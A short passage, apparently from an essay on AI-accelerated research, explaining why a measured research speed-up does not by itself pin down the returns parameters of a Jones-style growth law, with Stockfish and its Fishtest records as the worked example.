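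The measured speed-up is not an estimate of r. In the Jones law, it depends on λ and on how much AI has added to research input. If λ were 0.392, as for Stockfish, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require almost four times the input. The speed-up alone is also not enough to estimate β. If improvements were getting much harder to find, growth in a company's staff, computers and AI systems could hide it. Estimating β would require a dated record of both input and progress, like the one Fishtest and the regression tests provide for Stockfish.
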